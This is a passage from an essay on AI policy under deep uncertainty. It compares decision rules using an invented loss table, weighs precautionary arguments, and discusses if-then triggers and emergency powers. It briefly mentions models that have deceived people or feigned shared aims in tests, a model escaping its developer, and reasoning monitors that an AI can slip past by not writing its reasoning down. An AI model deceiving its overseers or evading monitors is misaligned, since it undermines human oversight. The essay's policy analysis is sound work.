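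That study used fifty years of data to rule out implausible futures. Nobody has such a record for advanced AI, so analysts would have to invent most of the futures and would leave out any form they had not thought of. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls this harder problem *ignorance*, where people don't even know all the possible outcomes. Some precautions still help because they don't require anyone to predict the event. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 110 strategies used in different fields, and many are of this kind, such as several layers of defence.

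*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) recommends Robust Decision Making for the policies in which AI companies say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Mengesha did not run a Robust Decision Making test but used the method's ideas to criticise the policies. Planning around a forecast tends to fail because people either can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or trust it and are unprepared when it proves wrong. Mengesha found that the companies had firm triggers for their own decisions but handled each kind of hazard separately and assumed prevention would work. They had no shared plan for a model that escapes its developer but can't yet improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories.

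Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking. Anyone who crosses a road acts on some estimate of the danger, and so does a government that does nothing about AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, answers that making a choice doesn't make the estimate behind it reliable. He gives the example of his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars and strangers, which doesn't mean they know the odds. A government can't avoid acting as if it had a probability, but since that probability may be unreliable, it can ask how wrong the probability would have to be before another choice became better.

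### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government considers three forms of AI and assigns each strategy a loss under each form. The loss combines harm from AI, lost benefits and lost liberty. The numbers here are invented, and higher is worse. The last three columns apply three rules, with the best result for each rule in bold.

| Strategy | Familiar large model | Many agents | Cheap small system | Expected loss | Worst case | Largest regret |
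|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost preparation | 10 | 20 | 80 | **20** | 80 | 30 |
| Delay | 20 | 25 | 70 | 26.5 | 70 | **20** |
| Restriction | 40 | 45 | 50 | 42.5 | **50** | 30 |

To find the *expected loss*, the government multiplies the loss under each form by that form's probability and adds the results. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected loss from preparation is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 20, the lowest of the three.

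*Worst-case choice*, also called maximin, ignores probabilities. The government finds the largest loss in each row and chooses the strategy whose largest loss is smallest. Here it chooses restriction, because the loss from restriction never exceeds 50.

*Regret* is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the form that arrives. If the cheap system arrives, restriction is the best choice, with a loss of 50. Preparation has a loss of 80, so its regret is 30. A government that follows the *minimax regret* rule chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Delay is not the best choice under any form, but its loss is never more than 20 above that of the best choice.

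Climate researchers already use these rules. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) warns that choosing by the worst case is often too conservative. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by minimax regret because experts disagree about which models are right, and finds that this favours faster cuts in emissions.

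Robust Decision Making more often uses another test, counting the futures in which a strategy's regret stays below some tolerable level. If the government can tolerate a regret of 20, delay passes under all three forms and preparation under only two. If it can tolerate only 10, both pass under two. The choice of tolerable level therefore matters as much as the choice of rule.

The government can also work backwards from the decision to the probabilities. Suppose that a familiar large model remains twice as likely as many agents, and let c be the probability of the cheap small system. The expected losses are then

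preparation: 13.3 + 66.7c

delay: 21.7 + 48.3c

restriction: 41.7 + 8.3c

Preparation has the lowest expected loss when c is below about 45 per cent. Delay is slightly better from there to 50 per cent, and restriction is best above that. Someone who thinks c is 3 per cent and someone who thinks it is 30 per cent can therefore agree on preparation without settling their disagreement about AI.

The results also depend heavily on the loss of 50, which is based on restriction working fairly well against a cheap system. Byrnes doubts that it would. If small groups evaded the rules and the loss were 75, delay would be better than restriction under every form.

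A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that removing one strategy can change how it ranks the others. If the legislature rules out restriction, the best available result against a cheap system is delay's 70, so preparation's largest regret falls from 30 to 10. Delay's largest regret is also 10, so the rule no longer favours delay over preparation, although nothing about either strategy has changed.

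People disagree about which decision rule is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. A chemical might save the lake, but the lake might also recover without it or die regardless. The chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as a loss of 5, and the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12. Minimax regret favours using the chemical, because the largest regret is 5 with it and 7 without it. Worst-case choice favours leaving the lake alone, because using the chemical might lead to both losses, 17 in all. Some precautions against AI carry a similar danger, since people could give up years of medical progress or much of their liberty and still suffer the catastrophe.

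### Reasons to accept higher costs

Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, gave an influential defence of worst-case choice in limited circumstances. He imagines a choice between one option where you either get $100 or get shot, and another where you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second seems clearly better, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

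Building on the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner concludes that people should avoid the worst outcome when four conditions hold.

1. They have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Advanced AI arguably meets the first, third and fourth conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on the precaution. Few people would mind giving up the small sums that reporting rules and testing offices cost, but a long delay might mean giving up cures for most major diseases, if Amodei is right about what AI can do. Gardiner's principle therefore supports modest precautions much more clearly than ones that involve hard trade-offs. Sunstein raises the related objection that the principle risks being trivial, since everyone would remove a possible catastrophe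 if they had to give up almost nothing to do so.

Sunstein still thinks choosing by the worst case can be reasonable when the precaution has real drawbacks. It makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, their possible gains don't differ hugely, and the precaution doesn't itself cause extreme losses. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive in some circumstances, for instance when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

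The possibility of irreversible harm is a separate reason for precaution. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who don't know how likely or how large such a harm is should make some sacrifice now to keep the option of preventing it later. Waiting a year to publish a model's weights preserves a choice, because a developer can't take them back once they are published. The argument is weaker for a long delay, because the deaths of people waiting for a cure are irreversible too.

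Waiting for better evidence can also make a precaution useless. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that closing borders works best early in a pandemic, when governments know least about the disease. A harm that doubles every day grows about a thousandfold in ten days, while the cost of an extra safeguard may rise only in proportion to how long it is in place. The paper therefore argues that cost-benefit analysis can itself favour early action when AI systems are closely connected and failures can spread between them. This reasoning applies to agents that share flaws or a program that copies itself, but not to a harm that would stay in one place while people studied it.

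Someone can also give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else, as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests. Suppose the government in the invented example scores each strategy by a weighted average of its worst case and its expected loss. Preparation is best until the worst case gets about 39 per cent of the weight, and restriction becomes best at about 44 per cent. Only a strong aversion to risk would therefore justify restriction here.

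### Reasons to resist them

Precautions also carry risks. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strongest version of the principle paralysing, because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk that the principle would forbid. AI might help cause a pandemic or help stop one. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 per cent chance of a serious hidden danger. A regulator who considered only the worst case would have to reject it.

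Phillips-Robins also points out that no policy rules out the worst outcome. Preparation, delay and restriction all leave some chance of human extinction, so they have the same worst case, and worst-case choice can't rank them. The table avoids this problem only because each number is an average over the possible outcomes under one form of AI. Computing that average requires probabilities, which worst-case choice was supposed to do without.

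Under expected loss, by contrast, **tiny probabilities of enormous losses** can outweigh everything else. In the table, the expected loss from preparation is 22.5 lower than from restriction. Suppose somebody describes a further danger that only restriction would prevent and gives it a one-in-a-million probability. If the loss is more than 22.5 million, restriction becomes the better choice. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million danger of this kind from a one-in-a-billion one, so whoever imagines the largest disaster could decide the policy.

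Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. A 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than a certainty of saving one. A slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still, and repeating this step eventually leads to a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. Anyone who rejects the last gamble has to say which step was wrong. Phillips-Robins replies that extraordinary claims usually deserve such low probabilities that they shouldn't dominate, and would have officials give a plausible verbal argument whenever a calculation depends on a very small chance of a very large loss.

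This objection is strong against speculative dangers but much weaker against a risk of several per cent. Greenblatt's estimate of 3 per cent is not tiny by the standards of engineering or medicine, so people may think it is wrong but can't dismiss it merely for being small.

**Emergency powers** can last longer than the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and it was still in force more than 40 years later because his successors kept renewing it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, but it gave other companies a continuing reason to seek approval before releasing their own models.

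The worst-case argument can apply to governments as well as AI. Vermeule, in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, describes opponents of the US constitution who thought the possibility of abuse was reason enough to withhold a power. One proposed as an axiom that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that would injure them, apparently without asking how likely the injury was. In the example, if restriction could lead to a permanent dictatorship with a loss of 90, its worst case would be the worst of the three.

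A government that tries to prevent every worst case may also run out of money. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many serious dangers of known probability. After paying to eliminate the first catastrophe, it might have nothing left for a serious danger with a 90 per cent chance of happening. An AI budget that bought complete protection against one form could likewise leave nothing for other serious dangers.

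### Values that resist a common scale

People who agree about every fact may still disagree about what to do, because the table combines lives, cures and liberties in a single number, and they may weigh these differently. Research on AI could not settle that disagreement. Suppose that 35 points of the loss from restriction are lost liberty, whatever form AI takes. Someone who cares half as much about liberty as the table assumes would put the losses from restriction at 22.5, 27.5 and 32.5. The largest regret from restriction would then be 12.5, against 37.5 for delay and 47.5 for preparation. Someone who cares twice as much about liberty would put those losses at 75, 80 and 85, making restriction the worst choice under every form.

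Worst-case choice requires less agreement about values than the other two rules. People only have to rank the outcomes, whereas expected loss and regret require them to say how much worse one outcome is than another. But even ranking can be difficult. For example, people may disagree about whether permanent surveillance of everyone would be worse than a disaster that killed 10 million people.

Some people think certain losses are so bad that no gain could make up for them. The economist Jonathan Aldred has used this idea to explain why someone might care little about gains above a safe minimum. The idea works best when people see only one outcome this way. If one citizen sees extinction this way and another sees permanent tyranny this way, and every strategy leaves some chance of both, no strategy will satisfy both citizens.

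A legislature could instead set minimum standards that every strategy must meet and compare only the strategies that pass. Sunstein cites experiments on dividing goods in which most people wanted the highest average result, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. For AI, one standard might forbid surveillance inside private homes, and another might forbid training a model whose weights the developer can't protect. Lawmakers would not have to decide how many lives a given amount of privacy is worth unless every strategy failed one of the standards.

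They could also ask analysts to report deaths, lost income, delayed medicine and lost liberties separately. This would make the comparison harder to read, but it would show who bears each loss. A single total can hide that a strategy protects one group by sacrificing another. Patients would bear much of the loss from delay, while people who want to build and publish software would bear more of the loss from restriction.

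### Agreeing in advance when to do more

A government can begin with modest precautions and agree in advance what evidence would justify delay or restriction. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how this could work. A company or regulator identifies an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and requires costly protections only for models that have it. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six abilities that might deserve such planning.

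In the invented example, suppose the government prepares, watches for a cheap small system, and switches to restriction if it gets a warning. Acting late makes the loss from the cheap system 55 instead of 50. If the warning comes in time in half of cases, the average loss from that system is 67.5, compared with 80 under preparation alone. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm under each of the other forms. The resulting unnecessary restriction would raise the average losses under those forms from 10 to 13 and from 20 to 22.5.

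With the original probabilities, the expected loss from this plan is 21.3, slightly more than the 20 from preparation alone. Its largest regret is 17.5, compared with 20 for delay. The trigger therefore protects against the worst form in exchange for slightly larger losses in the more likely ones. It would also have a lower expected loss than preparation alone if the chance of a false alarm were below about 5 per cent.

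Mengesha warns that false alarms make people trust a trigger less and create pressure to weaken it, while missed warnings let the danger grow. Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can also discourage people from cooperating to stay below it, as happened in experiments modelled on climate change.

To help organisations coordinate, Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans. An authority would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating which warning they would act on, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Some might also put up money they would lose if they failed to act. The authority could then find gaps before a crisis, such as two companies each expecting the other to shut something down. But organisations might file impressive plans they had no ability or intention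 to carry out, and a company might lobby to keep an inconvenient crisis off the list.

### Keeping the commitment

Triggers are only useful if people act on them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review.

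A company that has made no commitment can still choose to slow down, but outsiders have little basis for predicting whether it will. A law could make a trigger harder to abandon, but also harder to correct if it is badly designed.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, argues that people have already ignored triggers they would once have considered reasonable. In 2020, someone might have proposed pausing AI development if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done these things and development has continued, so the essay concludes that companies should pause now. But the imagined triggers may have been too broad, since a model that deceives someone in a laboratory test may be far too weak to cause a catastrophe. This is a reason to write down both the ability and the degree of danger in advance, because otherwise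 people can always say they meant something worse.

### Forms that slip past a trigger

Even a trigger that everyone intends to obey can depend on assumptions about the AI's form. Tests of single models before release can miss capabilities that customers get from longer reasoning or from groups of agents, and a monitor that checks written reasoning is useless for an AI that doesn't write its reasoning down. Triggers based on weapons or cyberattacks would also miss a gradual change in which millions of people came to depend on the same unreliable AI adviser.

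Planners can reduce this problem by describing the harmful effect without specifying the kind of AI. "Any system or group of systems that can take over a power grid" covers more forms than "a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that can take over a power grid." Mengesha would add triggers based on effects in society as well as on technical tests. Kolt and colleagues also see advantages in open-ended standards, because nobody can list every possibility beforehand. But officials can more easily dispute whether an open-ended standard applies, and a government under pressure may decide that it doesn't.

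Some triggers could instead take effect when an assumption fails. For example, a regulator might order a new assessment within 30 days if a system matched leading models with a hundredth of their training compute, or if a group of agents routinely did dangerous work that none of its members could do alone. The first response could be modest, such as testing the system and warning other governments, because neither finding would prove that a catastrophe was near. If the assessment couldn't rule out serious danger, the regulator could impose stricter temporary limits. Each limit should have an expiry date and a stated condition for lifting it, so that a false alarm doesn't lead to permanent restrictions.

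Small groups that work in secret would remain the hardest case, because a government that wanted protection against such a group would have to pay for it before any trigger could reveal that the group existed.
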